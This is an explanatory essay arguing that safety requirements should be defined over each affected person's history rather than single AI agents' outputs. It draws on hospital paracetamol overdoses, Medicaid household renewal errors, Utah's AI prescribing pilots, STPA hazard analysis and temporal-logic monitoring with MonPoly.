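# Defining AI safety over the affected person instead of the AI agent

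## Why safe systems can still add up to harm for one person

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of its everyday work is testing, in which an evaluator gives a system a question or a task and scores the answer, decision or sequence of actions it produces. These tests check requirements placed on the system. For example, a medical chatbot must not recommend a dangerous dose, and a benefits program must apply the eligibility rules correctly.

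A safety requirement can also be written about the affected person, such as "No adult patient receives more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours" or "every newborn has a test result by day 17". Neither requirement refers to a system, and whether it is met depends on everything that happened to that patient or baby, whichever people or systems were involved. Few researchers have tested this approach to AI safety under any one name, and much of the evidence for it comes from health screening, benefits administration and gambling protection, often where no AI agent was involved.

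The affected person is anyone whose health, money, liberty or entitlements a system changes, even if they never used the system. A touchpoint is a single occasion when an automated system or a human worker does something to or for that person, such as writing a prescription or rejecting a claim. An agent-level check tests one AI system's outputs or actions without considering the person's wider history. A person-level property, also called entity-centric, is a requirement about the person's condition or history, whichever systems produced it. Many of these properties are invariants, which in programming are conditions that must hold at every moment, and here they must hold for every person covered. For example, a bank might require that no savings account ever fall below zero. A monitor is software that reads events as they arrive and reports when a person-level property is violated or about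 to be.

### Two correct orders and one overdose

Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is one of the most common hospital painkillers, and too much of it damages the liver. The usual adult limit is 4 g a day. Suppose one doctor orders 1 g every six hours, which adds up to exactly 4 g a day, and the order passes its dose check. A second doctor, called about the same patient's pain, adds a combination tablet containing 325 mg of paracetamol, four times a day. That order adds up to 1.3 g a day and also passes. The patient receives 5.3 g a day, about a third over the limit. The same thing would happen if either doctor were an AI prescriber with a perfect score on a dosing test.

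The 325 mg in the example is the limit that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set in 2011 on the paracetamol in each prescription tablet that combines it with an opioid, according to Michigan Medicine's *Did FDA regulation reduce high rates of opioid-acetaminophen overdoses?* Because the limit applies to a product, patients still have to add up their own daily total, and many people do not know the daily maximum, according to the same article.

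Hospitals fairly often exceed the limit. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020) examined a Swiss hospital's medication records for 2017. Of 13,196 adults who received paracetamol, 2,292 (17.4%) got more than 4 g on at least one calendar day. Of those, 2,204 received exactly 5 g, one standard dose too many, and nobody received more than 6 g.

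Unlike in the example, the usual cause was a switch from intravenous to oral paracetamol in which staff did not allow for the time of the last dose. This explained 87.9% of the cases, while a second paracetamol product or an overlapping on-demand order explained under 2.9%. The switch is also a problem of addition, because each order can stay within the daily limit while the doses given under both on the same day exceed it.

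Exceeding 4 g once is far from causing liver failure. For the patients with the largest or repeated overdoses, the researchers had later liver values in only five cases and saw no relevant rise. Among 21 patients who weighed under 50 kg and exceeded 4 g, one had a temporary rise to about three times the earlier value. This is weak evidence for or against harm. Overdoses lasted longer at two American academic medical centres. According to MDedge's *Excessive Acetaminophen Dosing Seen Among Inpatients*, nearly half of the overdosed patients there received 5 g or more a day, and 40% received excessive doses for three days or more.

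The right limit also depends on the patient's weight. Product information for paracetamol sets a second ceiling of 60 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 48 kg patient, that is 2.88 g a day, so the ordinary order of 1 g four times a day is an overdose on its own. In the Swiss data, 158 of the 525 patients under 50 kg exceeded this ceiling. An order-level check without weight data cannot identify these patients.

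The Swiss hospital also had a monitor, a rule-based program with no language model. Every five minutes it read the record of administered doses, added up each patient's last 24 hours, and raised an alert if the total was too high, if the dose was too high for the patient's weight, or if two doses came too close together. It caught 34 of the 39 patients who received more than 5 g on a calendar day, but only 28.3% of those who received between 4 and 5 g, mainly because nurses could record a dose up to an hour before giving it and the program left such doses out of the sum. Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues did not compare overdose rates before and after the program arrived, so whether it reduced them is unknown. They also excluded patients treated in the emergency department or intensive care, because those units used different software. A dose given in intensive care in the morning would probably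 have been missing from the ward's total that afternoon.

### Why the separate checks do not add up

If one check guarantees that source A supplies at most 4 g, and another guarantees the same for source B, together they guarantee only that the patient gets at most 8 g, and with five sources, 20 g. Engineers call a property compositional if a whole has it whenever all its parts do, so a daily dose limit is not compositional. A hospital could keep the total within 4 g by dividing the allowance in advance, say 2 g for each of two sources, but then a patient who needs 4 g from a single order could not get it.

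Unlike harms that add up across systems, an omission leaves no output for anyone to examine. If the post loses one baby's blood sample, an AI system that reads newborn samples can still be right about every sample it receives, and its accuracy score will stay at 100%.

Gaps between services can also harm a patient, even when each system works correctly. For example, a hospital's referral system might send a complete and accurate letter to a clinic, whose intake system correctly rejects it because the patient lives outside the clinic's area. Both systems log a finished task, and the patient waits for an appointment that nobody is arranging. Harm can build up over time in a similar way. If a care home's monthly check flags only a loss of more than 2 kg since the previous visit, a 70 kg resident who loses 1 kg every month can pass it eight times in a row and end up at 62 kg, 11% lighter than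 when she started.

The argument so far assumes that each check runs without the patient's shared history. If every prescriber's software could read one running total of the patient's paracetamol, the second order in the example would fail its check, preventing the overdose. For many harms, sharing the history may be the cheapest fix, but it can still fail. Two systems that read the total at the same moment, find 3 g, and each add 1 g will bring the patient to 5 g, unless the software makes one wait for the other. The history also has to be complete, and supermarket purchases of paracetamol may not be recorded. A check that runs only when somebody places an order won't help a patient everyone has forgotten, because nobody places one. Moreover, a check that adds up everything the patient has received already tests a person-level property, although it does so at a single touchpoint.

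The converse also fails, because a system can be unsafe even when nobody is harmed. A prescribing system might propose dangerous doses every week while an alert pharmacist stops each one. Every patient stays under the limit, but the system still needs repair. Person-level requirements therefore supplement agent-level checks and cannot replace them.

### Whose trajectory?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and adjusts until the task is finished. Harm can build up over many steps, so researchers who test agents already know that a single output is too small a unit for judging safety. Much of the 2026 literature evaluates whole "trajectories" instead, but these nearly always follow the agent rather than the affected person.

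*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating agentic systems. It concludes that trustworthy deployment depends on validating trajectories in context, whereas older practice tested components in isolation. These trajectories are the system's own, since the review included only papers that evaluated a system running over several steps, for instance by planning ahead, calling tools or carrying memory forward. Of the 262 papers, 105 mainly addressed behaviour and only 14 addressed temporal validity, which concerns whether the evidence for an agent still holds as its memory, software and surroundings change. Even these 14 follow an agent through time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts don't measure their quality.

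*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, averaging about nine turns each. Each record contains the user's requests, the agent's replies, its calls to software tools and what those tools returned. The model under test labels the whole record safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, names the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed. GPT-5.4, the best of the models tested, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 76.7%. The harm categories include physical and financial harm to people, but the model judges each record only on its own contents. If two prescribing agents had written the two paracetamol orders, they would have produced two records, and a careful judge could label both safe.

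A person trajectory, by contrast, is the time-ordered record of a person's states and of what was done to them. For the Swiss patients, it would look something like "1 g by drip at 08:00, 1 g by drip at 14:00, switch to tablets, 1 g by mouth at 16:00". It includes events from several agents' trajectories, as well as events that involved no software, such as a fall at home. It continues after each agent has finished its task and may last decades, while an agent trajectory may last a minute.

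Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, come closer to the person-level idea than most. They argue that a series of individually permitted actions can break an invariant without an attacker. In one of their examples, a clinical agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, and the hospital violates the total observation time its care pathway requires. They also criticise existing enforcement for covering one agent at a time, which makes it unsuitable for violations that arise between agents. They propose verifying the agents' behaviour over "the lifetime of an execution". This would catch the early discharges, but it would not obviously detect that nobody telephoned a patient who went home on time, because the execution would already be over.

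### Prescription by prescription in Utah

The distinction matters when one person deals with several automated systems, which is becoming more common in health care. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, write that health software already has agent-like functions, often in administrative work that nobody formally classes as clinical. They expect the most valuable near-term agents to handle referrals, insurers' prior approval of treatment, reminders for overdue care and follow-up from disease registries, all jobs in which nurses and clerks now click between several programs. A single hospital patient could plausibly encounter all of these agents. They ask who is responsible for an insurer's refusal that arrives a week after an agent filed the request, and whether the care team learns of it in time. These questions concern the patient's trajectory, although Roberts and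 Kowalczyk propose governing the pathway that the AI system takes.

Utah is the clearest current example. The state can waive some of its rules for twelve months so that a company can test an AI service under supervision. In October 2026 it approved the first AI system there to issue new prescriptions, for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). Four days later, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covered four companies: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. August AI, which will authorise routine refills, had not yet started, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The newest pilots could end with the technology providing care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's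 health*).

The other three services loosen supervision in similar steps. The Doctronic figures below come from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Legion figures from a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet, and the Nolla figures from ASCO AI in Oncology.

| Pilot | What the AI may issue | Physician approves beforehand | Physician reviews afterwards | Later |
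|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of nearly 200 common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | Renewals of maintenance psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | New prescriptions and refills of acne treatments for the skin | 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | A sample each week |

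Supervision throughout focuses on individual prescriptions. Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of requests in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. Doctronic's benchmarks include the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. When 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, officials declined because a physician was still approving every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) invited the board to look at agreement rates and how often cases went to a human.

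Utah's rules do take the patient's history into account. Doctronic's system must query Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, and check the patient's other medicines and supplements for interactions. The rules also limit how many renewals patients can have before they see a clinician again, which is in effect a person-level property. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incident, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

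Still, the gaps are easy to find in theory. The first two entries on Doctronic's list of permitted medicines are paracetamol and a headache pill that contains paracetamol. If the interaction step missed that combination, the later sampling would be unlikely to catch it. With 10% of renewals sampled, the chance that two particular renewals for one patient are both included is about 1%, and with 5% it is about 0.25%. A reviewer who opened the full medication list would need to see only one of the renewals, so much depends on whether reviewers open that list.

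Overlap between companies is harder to guard against. Doctronic's list includes common antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine, and Legion's service renews antidepressants of the same class. Doctronic verifies each patient's identity partly to prevent anyone from collecting extra refills through several accounts, but that check doesn't cover accounts at other companies. A second renewal from Legion might still show up through Surescripts, or a pharmacist might notice it. The state's own evaluation would be less likely to detect such overlap, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to strip identities from individual patients' data before sharing them for outside validation. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it means an outside evaluator could not readily match a Nolla patient to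 the same person's renewals from another company.

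## Choosing the person, the harm and the signs to track

Utah's officials measure how often physicians agree with an AI system about a prescription. To check a person-level property, somebody first has to decide whose condition to follow and what would count as harm to them. A team can do this in four steps:

1. List everyone the service affects, including people who never use it.
2. Name the losses each of them could suffer.
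3. Name the states that lead to those losses.
4. Choose signs of those states that records can show.

In the paracetamol example, the affected person is the patient, the loss is liver damage, the state is that the patient has received more than 4 g in 24 hours, and the sign is the sum of the recorded doses. A sign can differ from the state it stands for, as it did when the Swiss hospital's program missed doses that nurses had recorded early.

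### Losses before components

The first three steps follow System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that grew out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a loss as the loss of anything stakeholders value, such as life, property or reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard because the wind, which engineers can't control, might carry it to a town. Engineers can control the release itself.

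The same reasoning applies to a child without health insurance. She may stay healthy until her coverage returns, and the agency can't control when she falls ill. It does control whether she has coverage, so the gap in coverage is the state to track.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep components out of both lists. For example, the hazard is an aircraft too close to another object, and "brake failure" is a possible cause. An analyst who starts from a list of parts will look for broken parts and may miss an accident in which every part worked. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends this point to AI systems, which might each operate exactly as their developers trained them and still lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it leaves the dangerous condition undefined. They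 ask analysts to write down any loss they decide to exclude.

The next steps in STPA are to map who controls what in the system and to work out how and why each control action could produce a hazard. STPA hazards usually describe one system, such as an aircraft or a plant, while a person-level check tests whether each individual is in the hazardous state. Identifying indicators of rising risk is one later use of STPA's results, but a person-level check has to consider signs earlier, because a monitor can't follow a state that leaves no trace in any record.

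The table applies the four steps to Medicaid renewals. Medicaid is the public health insurance that the US federal and state governments run jointly for people with low incomes or disabilities.

| Affected person | Possible loss | State that leads to it | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child on a parent's case | Treatment for an illness | Qualifies but has no coverage | Coverage ended over a missing form, while the income on file is under the child's limit |
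| Parent | Savings, through medical bills | Qualifies but has no coverage | Coverage ended over a missing form, then restarted within 90 days |
| Adult with a disability | Daily medicines or therapy | Has only a limited family-planning plan | Move out of the disability category with no recorded recovery |
| Baby of an enrolled mother | Early check-ups | Qualifies but has no coverage | Medicaid paid for the birth, but the baby has no enrolment |

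Each sign will produce some false alarms. For instance, the child's family may have moved to another state.

### A family of three and the wrong unit

People on Medicaid have to renew their coverage periodically. A pandemic rule stopped states from ending anyone's coverage for three years, and enrolment grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in April 2023 (Lieb, 2023, *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*). When the rule expired that spring, states had to review everyone enrolled.

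Federal rules require a state to begin with information it already has, such as wage data, and to renew coverage without contacting the person if that information is enough to confirm eligibility. Officials call this an ex parte, or automatic, renewal. Otherwise the state sends a form. If nobody returns it, coverage ends in a "procedural" termination, which means the state never found the person ineligible.

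In 29 states and Washington, D.C., computer systems ran the automatic renewal step on whole households. If the data were insufficient for one member, the state asked for a form covering everyone, and if no form came back, everyone lost coverage. On 30 August 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sent states a letter, *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level*, telling them to stop.

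The letter gives the example of a family of three, Martin, his wife Tina and their nine-year-old daughter Susie. In their state, adults qualify with a household income up to 133% of the federal poverty level, and children up to 250%. The family's recorded income is 90% of that level, so all three are under their limits, but the state can't confirm some other fact about Martin. The state must renew Tina's and Susie's coverage immediately and send a form about Martin alone. If he never returns it, he loses coverage and they keep theirs. A system that treats the household as one unit would end coverage for all three.

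Suppose instead that Martin returns the form and it shows an income of 140%. Both parents are now over the adult limit and lose coverage, but Susie keeps hers because 140% is far below her limit of 250%. The calculation uses the income the three share as a household, but the decision has to be made separately for each person.

The gap between the income limits for adults and children made children especially vulnerable. In most states the limit for adults was 133% of the federal poverty level or less, while the median limit for children, including the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), was 255%. In a family with an income between the two, only the children would pass the automatic check.

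By 21 September 2023, states had agreed to reinstate nearly 500,000 people, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). Lieb reported that Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that more than 100,000 people were affected, and that New York had wrongly dropped about 70,000 people, including 41,000 children. Massachusetts found about 4,800 affected people, none of them children, so the household rule could harm adults too.

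This was conventional eligibility software and involved no AI agent. A tester who compared it with a specification written for households would have found no fault. Cindy Beane, who ran West Virginia's program, told Lieb, "It was never clear that this was against the rule." The state directors' association, NAMD, also wrote that the issue had not come up before. Yet longstanding regulations cited in the CMS letter already used the right unit, requiring a decision "for each individual". Apparently nobody had checked the software's results against them.

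Using the wrong unit also made the damage harder to repair. A state that could not quickly tell which family members had wrongly lost coverage had to reinstate the whole household.

In the records, this error shows up as whole families losing coverage on the same day over the same missing form, even though their members have different income limits. A more direct test is to count the children who lost coverage over a form while the income on file was under their limit. National totals only hinted at the error. *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors*, from Georgetown CCF, a children's health policy centre, noted that almost a million children had left Medicaid in states with separate CHIP programs and available data. Analysts had expected many to move to CHIP, but its enrolment grew by only 14,000. Some of the other children may have gained insurance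 through a parent's job, so the gap alone could not identify the household error.

Choosing the individual as the unit of assessment doesn't guarantee correct results. Texas told CMS that it already assessed people individually, yet it had ended coverage for between 500,000 and 750,000 children. Georgetown CCF wrote that automatic renewals there were barely happening. KFF Health News reported that the US Government Accountability Office found system errors had caused about 100,000 eligible Texans to lose coverage.

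Since January 2024, states have had to give children under 19 twelve months of continuous eligibility, under a law explained in CMS's *Section 5112 Requirement for all States to Provide Continuous Eligibility to Children* (2023). This requirement is about the child, but it protects her only between renewals, so it would not have prevented the household error, which occurred at renewal.

### Automatic renewals in 2025 and 2026

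At the start of 2025, 29 states reported completing more than half of renewals automatically, according to Georgetown CCF's *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025). Temporary federal waivers had helped, for example by letting states renew people using income data from food assistance. Several waivers expired on 30 June 2025. States could permanently keep some of the methods the waivers allowed, but California and New Hampshire did not continue most of them. Georgetown CCF's *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) compared the quarters before and after the waivers expired.

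| | California, before | California, after | New Hampshire, before | New Hampshire, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed automatically | 78.0% | 35.7% | 74.4% | 26.8% |
| Renewed by any route | 90.8% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 64.2% |
| Procedural share of terminations | 65.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Automatic renewals fell in twenty states over the same period, but in eighteen of them the fall was no more than ten percentage points. That makes the waivers a likely cause of the steep falls in the other two. The figures can't show how many of the people who lost coverage still qualified.

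Nationally, 5.7 million people were due for renewal in May 2026, according to CMS's monthly snapshot, *May 2026* (2026). States renewed 48% of them automatically, with rates ranging from 7% to 82% by state, and another 20% through a form. They dropped 15%, roughly 850,000 people, for procedural reasons and had not finished processing 13%. Only about 5% returned a form that showed they no longer qualified.

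From January 2027, states that expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act must renew adults in the expansion group every six months instead of every twelve, and most of those adults must also meet work requirements. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, reported that states may wait until 30 June 2027 to end coverage over the work requirements while they test their systems. According to a CMS bulletin, states have until 31 December 2026 to comply with all federal renewal rules, including the one that the household systems violated.

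AI has a small part in this work so far. Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies as States Prepare*, found 15 states using AI to support eligibility and enrolment, including five that used it to read information from uploaded documents. An AI system could read every document correctly, and the program that receives the information could still drop an eligible child. In 44 states, software automatically closes a case around the renewal date if it has registered no renewal information. Only 38 states flag unprocessed papers regardless of how they arrived, up from 33 a year earlier.

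### People who never use the system

Susie doesn't fill in forms or phone the agency, but she does have her own eligibility decision. In other services, a child may not appear in the records at all. Suppose an automated system wrongly stops unemployment payments to a father with two children. That is one error on one claim, but three people may go short of food.

An error in one data field can also affect everyone in a household. In Tennessee, DiJuana Davis and her children lost Medicaid in 2019 after a new system filled in an address where she had never lived, according to a lawsuit described by KFF Health News.

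A team can include these people by recording who depends on each payment or policy, then checking the requirement for each of them. This means collecting data about children who never asked for the service. The team also has to decide where to stop, because the father's landlord may lose rent too. It may reasonably leave out the landlord, but if it follows Leveson and Thomas's advice to write down excluded losses, anyone reviewing the analysis can see that it did.

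The team can check whether a monitor has missed such people by comparing its total with the number of people in the households served. If 10,000 claims cover 24,000 people and the monitor follows 10,000, it is counting claims, not people. Trouble may also appear first in someone else's records, such as a school's report of a hungry pupil whose father's claim looks properly closed.

### Proxies that measure contact

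A proxy is a measure that stands in for something harder to observe. Appointments, calls and prescriptions are tempting proxies for wellbeing because each leaves a record. Utah's Doctronic pilot, for example, tracks whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but that is weak evidence of whether the patients are well.

Marie Noon's case shows that a person's contact with services can be a poor measure of her wellbeing. Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan, applied for Medicaid in August 2025. The state denied her application in September, wrongly stating that she wasn't disabled, and didn't approve her until January, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*. Meanwhile, she paid hundreds of dollars for medicines, and her doctor agreed to fewer visits to keep her bills down. A measure of processing speed could have counted the September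 denial as a prompt decision, and a count of doctor's visits would have fallen just as it would if she had recovered.

Even enrolment is a poor measure of whether people have the right care. In 2024, mental health advocates told Michigan officials that the system was enrolling people with disabilities in Plan First, which covers only sexual health and family planning. Anyone tracking enrolment would have counted them as covered. In January 2025 the state changed its system to consider every other kind of coverage first, though it said this was "not to correct system errors". Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, told KFF Health News it had found no anomalies causing routine denials for people with disabilities.

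Enrolment in the category that includes people with disabilities had fallen by 10% over about four years. People usually leave that category because they die or recover from a temporary disability, so the head of the mental health association found the drop unusual. The state attributed it to renewals after the pandemic, changes in people's circumstances and moves to other categories. To find out who was right, a reviewer would need more than the total and would have to check whether anything had changed about the individuals who moved from the disability category to Plan First.

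A proxy closer to the person's condition, such as whether she collects her medicine each month, can also fail. Noon paid cash for medicine, so Medicaid's claims would have shown none. Using two proxies that fail for different reasons therefore helps, as does investigating people whose results conflict. Calling a random sample of the people who look fine on both proxies would catch some of the remaining errors.

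### People with no record

The CMS renewal rates cover only people who were due for renewal, so they leave out anyone who never applied or who lost coverage earlier and never came back. A renewal rate can therefore improve while fewer eligible people have insurance. Suppose 100 people all remain eligible for two years. In the first year, 20 lose coverage over paperwork, so the renewal rate is 80%. In the second year, 8 of the 80 people due for renewal lose coverage, so the rate rises to 90%, but 28 of the original 100 are now uninsured.

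To notice this, the team needs a count of eligible people from a source outside the service. For newborns, that could be the birth register. For low-income adults, it may have to be a household survey, which can estimate how many people are missing but usually can't identify them. The error then appears as a gap between the outside count and the service's own.

A drop in enrolment is a weaker sign. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the number of children in Medicaid and CHIP fell by about 2 million, or 5%, according to CMS. Some of the children who left may no longer have qualified, and California changed how it counts enrolment partway through the year.

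Some people will appear in neither count, such as a homeless man whom no survey reaches. Outreach workers may be the only people who know about him. Some harms fall on a group without showing in any individual's record, and finding them requires comparing groups.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Leveson and Thomas write that stakeholders must identify the losses before the analysis begins, and that management, regulations or customers may define them. Analysts usually consult designers, managers, policymakers and operators, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). The researchers in that study included indirect stakeholders in an STPA of public-sector algorithms, citing these stakeholders' commitment to the public interest and different expertise. To keep the task manageable, the researchers asked them to focus on mapping the system and used their input in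 a full analysis later. The participants therefore had more influence on the map of the system than on the choice of losses.

Affected people can name losses that officials would probably miss. Noon described the stress of not knowing whether her medicine would cost $50 or $500 that month. An official's list might include "uninsured" and leave out months of unpredictable bills.

There are also good reasons not to rely on affected people alone. Those with time to attend a workshop may differ from those who are too ill or busy to come, and a small child needs someone else to speak for her. A patient can't feel the early stages of some harms, such as liver damage. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also notes that STPA is labour-intensive and needs experts.

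States' values also conflict. David Adkins of The Council of State Governments told Lieb that some states expected Medicaid enrollees to bear the burden of following the rules, while others tried to keep everyone who truly qualified. The first group might consider public money spent on ineligible people the worst loss, while the second might be most concerned about eligible people going without insurance. More frequent renewals could reduce the first loss and increase the second. The research organisation RAND projected that six-month checks would leave 923,000 fewer people on Medicaid in 2034, according to HFMA, an association for health-care finance professionals. To judge that figure, a state would need to know how many of those people still qualified, so it should track both losses.

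A reasonable compromise is to let affected people add losses to the list but not remove those the law already recognises. They could still argue about which losses should take priority. If the list is missing something important, some complaints and appeals will fit none of its categories. There may be few of these, because most people never find a lawyer. Disability Rights Michigan, the group that helped Noon, was getting calls about denials in her program, "maybe two or three a month", while the state said it knew of no widespread problem. So few calls could mean that the fault is rare or that few people know whom to call. Searching the state's records for denied applicants already listed as disabled would help show which.

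## Writing the requirement so that software can check it

A clerk can search a file for "coverage ended over a missing form". For a program to do the same, somebody has to specify whose records it reads, how long a gap in coverage may last and which events excuse the gap. Computer scientists write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. The formulas below replace some of its symbols with English words.

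### Five forms of requirement

The simplest form forbids a state. "No child whose income on file is under the limit is without coverage" becomes:

`ALWAYS ∀p: NOT (child(p) AND under_limit(p) AND uninsured(p))`

∀p means "for every person p", and ALWAYS means the rest of the formula must hold at every moment. If p stood for households, the formula would repeat the Medicaid error.

A deadline requires something to happen in time. For example, every referral must lead within 14 days to an appointment, a recorded refusal or a record that the patient has died:

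`ALWAYS ∀p, r: referral(p, r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 14 days] (appointment(p, r) OR refusal(p, r) OR death(p))`

The letter r identifies the referral, so an eye appointment can't satisfy a heart referral. Whoever writes the requirement also has to decide whether "appointment" means the day the clinic books it or the day the patient attends. If booking counts, a clinic can comply on day 3 by booking a date four months away. The time limit is essential because, without it, the appointment could always still come later, so no record could ever show a violation.

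A cumulative limit applies to a total over a moving window, as the paracetamol limit does. Suppose a benefits agency, a court and a landlord can each take money from a person's benefits to recover a debt, and nobody may lose more than £200 in any 30 days:

`ALWAYS ∀p, s: (s = SUM of a for p over ONCE[0, 30 days) deduction(p, a)) IMPLIES s ≤ 200`

ONCE refers to the past, and the round bracket excludes a deduction made exactly 30 days ago. A limit per calendar month would be weaker, since it would allow £200 on 31 January and another £200 the next day.

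A limit on the rate of decline compares two measurements of the same person. "No resident loses more than 5% of her weight within 180 days" becomes:

`ALWAYS ∀p, w, v: (weight(p, w) AND ONCE[0, 180 days] weight(p, v)) IMPLIES w ≥ 0.95 × v`

For the care-home resident who lost 1 kg a month from 70 kg, this rule would raise an alert at the fourth loss, when she weighs 66 kg, because 95% of 70 kg is 66.5 kg. The rule raises no alert if nobody weighs her, so it also needs a deadline for weighing her, such as at least once every 35 days.

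The last form forbids states from which nobody can still prevent the harm:

`ALWAYS ∀p: NOT dead_end(p)`

Suppose a claimant has 30 days to appeal and must attach a doctor's letter that takes seven days to arrive. If she hasn't requested the letter by day 23, her appeal is already lost, although the deadline is a week away. A useful alert has to reach someone before day 23. A monitor can't identify where such states begin from past events alone, so someone has to supply a model of what can still happen. A softer requirement limits the probability of reaching a harmful state.

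### Why totals need a richer logic

Propositional temporal logic, the simplest kind, is built from statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "Ana has a deduction today". It has no variables for people or amounts. To write out the £200 limit directly, an author would have to list every forbidden combination of amounts for Ana, then again for Ben. About four trillion sets of whole-pound amounts add up to exactly £200. A cleverer encoding would be much shorter, but it would still need a separate copy for each person, including people who join next year.

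Metric first-order temporal logic adds time limits ("metric") and variables for people and data ("first-order"), so one line can state the referral deadline for everyone. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes each event in this logic as a mini "database" that a formula can query. Totals are still awkward to express. The requirement's author could forbid any two deductions from exceeding £200 together, then any three, then any four, but would need thousands of such clauses if a deduction can be as small as a penny.

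In *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015) solved this by adding operators for sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums. The operators can group results by person, as SQL database queries do. Their test program was faster than the database PostgreSQL, partly because PostgreSQL doesn't process events in time order. STREAM, a system built for continuous data, was faster still, but its query language handled time less well.

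### Five deductions and two people

These operators became part of MonPoly, a monitoring program described in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017). The user supplies a requirement, and MonPoly searches the events for people who break it. Its output therefore names the person and the total instead of only reporting that a violation occurred.

To check the £200 limit, MonPoly keeps a list of recent deductions. When an event arrives, MonPoly deletes entries at least 30 days old, adds the new one, sums each person's deductions and compares each total with the limit.

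| Day | New deduction | Entry deleted | Entries kept | Ana's total | Ben's total | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, £120 | None | 1 | £120 | £0 | None |
| 10 | Ben, £150 | None | 2 | £120 | £150 | None |
| 20 | Ana, £120 | None | 3 | £240 | £150 | Ana, £240 |
| 35 | Ben, £40 | Day 1 | 3 | £120 | £190 | None |
| 45 | Ben, £150 | Day 10 | 3 | £120 | £190 | None |

Ben loses £340 in all, more than Ana, but never more than £190 within 30 days. If another event had arrived on day 25, MonPoly would have reported Ana again, because her total would still have been £240. Whoever handles the alerts would then have to recognise that both were about the same problem.

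The logic works with sets, in which identical items count once, so a careless formula would treat Ana's two £120 deductions as one. Her total would stay at £120, and MonPoly would miss the violation. Basin and his co-authors avoid this by attaching each event's position in the log to the amount. Without the position, the monitor would be worst at catching regular, equal deductions, which are probably the most common kind.

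Memory grows with the number of recent events. A million people with five deductions a month would require storing about five million entries. Propositional monitoring, by contrast, needs only a fixed amount of memory, according to *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties*. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) tested MonPoly on a deliberately difficult case, with frequent events and long windows, and found that MonPoly did not scale because it stored every occurrence in the window.

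A simple remedy for limits on individuals is to have separate computers each monitor some of the people, since Ana's total doesn't depend on Ben's deductions. Basin and colleagues did something similar at Google, splitting a log of more than 26 billion events and running MonPoly on the pieces. Dividing people among computers works only if all of Ana's records reach the same computer, so the systems must identify her in the same way.

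### Events that arrive late or never

MonPoly needs events in chronological order. Suppose a court deducts £30 from Ben on day 12, but the record arrives on day 36. Ben's true total on day 35 is £220, so MonPoly misses a violation that day. If the agency dates the record by its arrival, MonPoly raises an alert on day 36, one day late. It then raises a false alert on day 45, because it still counts the £30 when Ben's true total has fallen back to £190.

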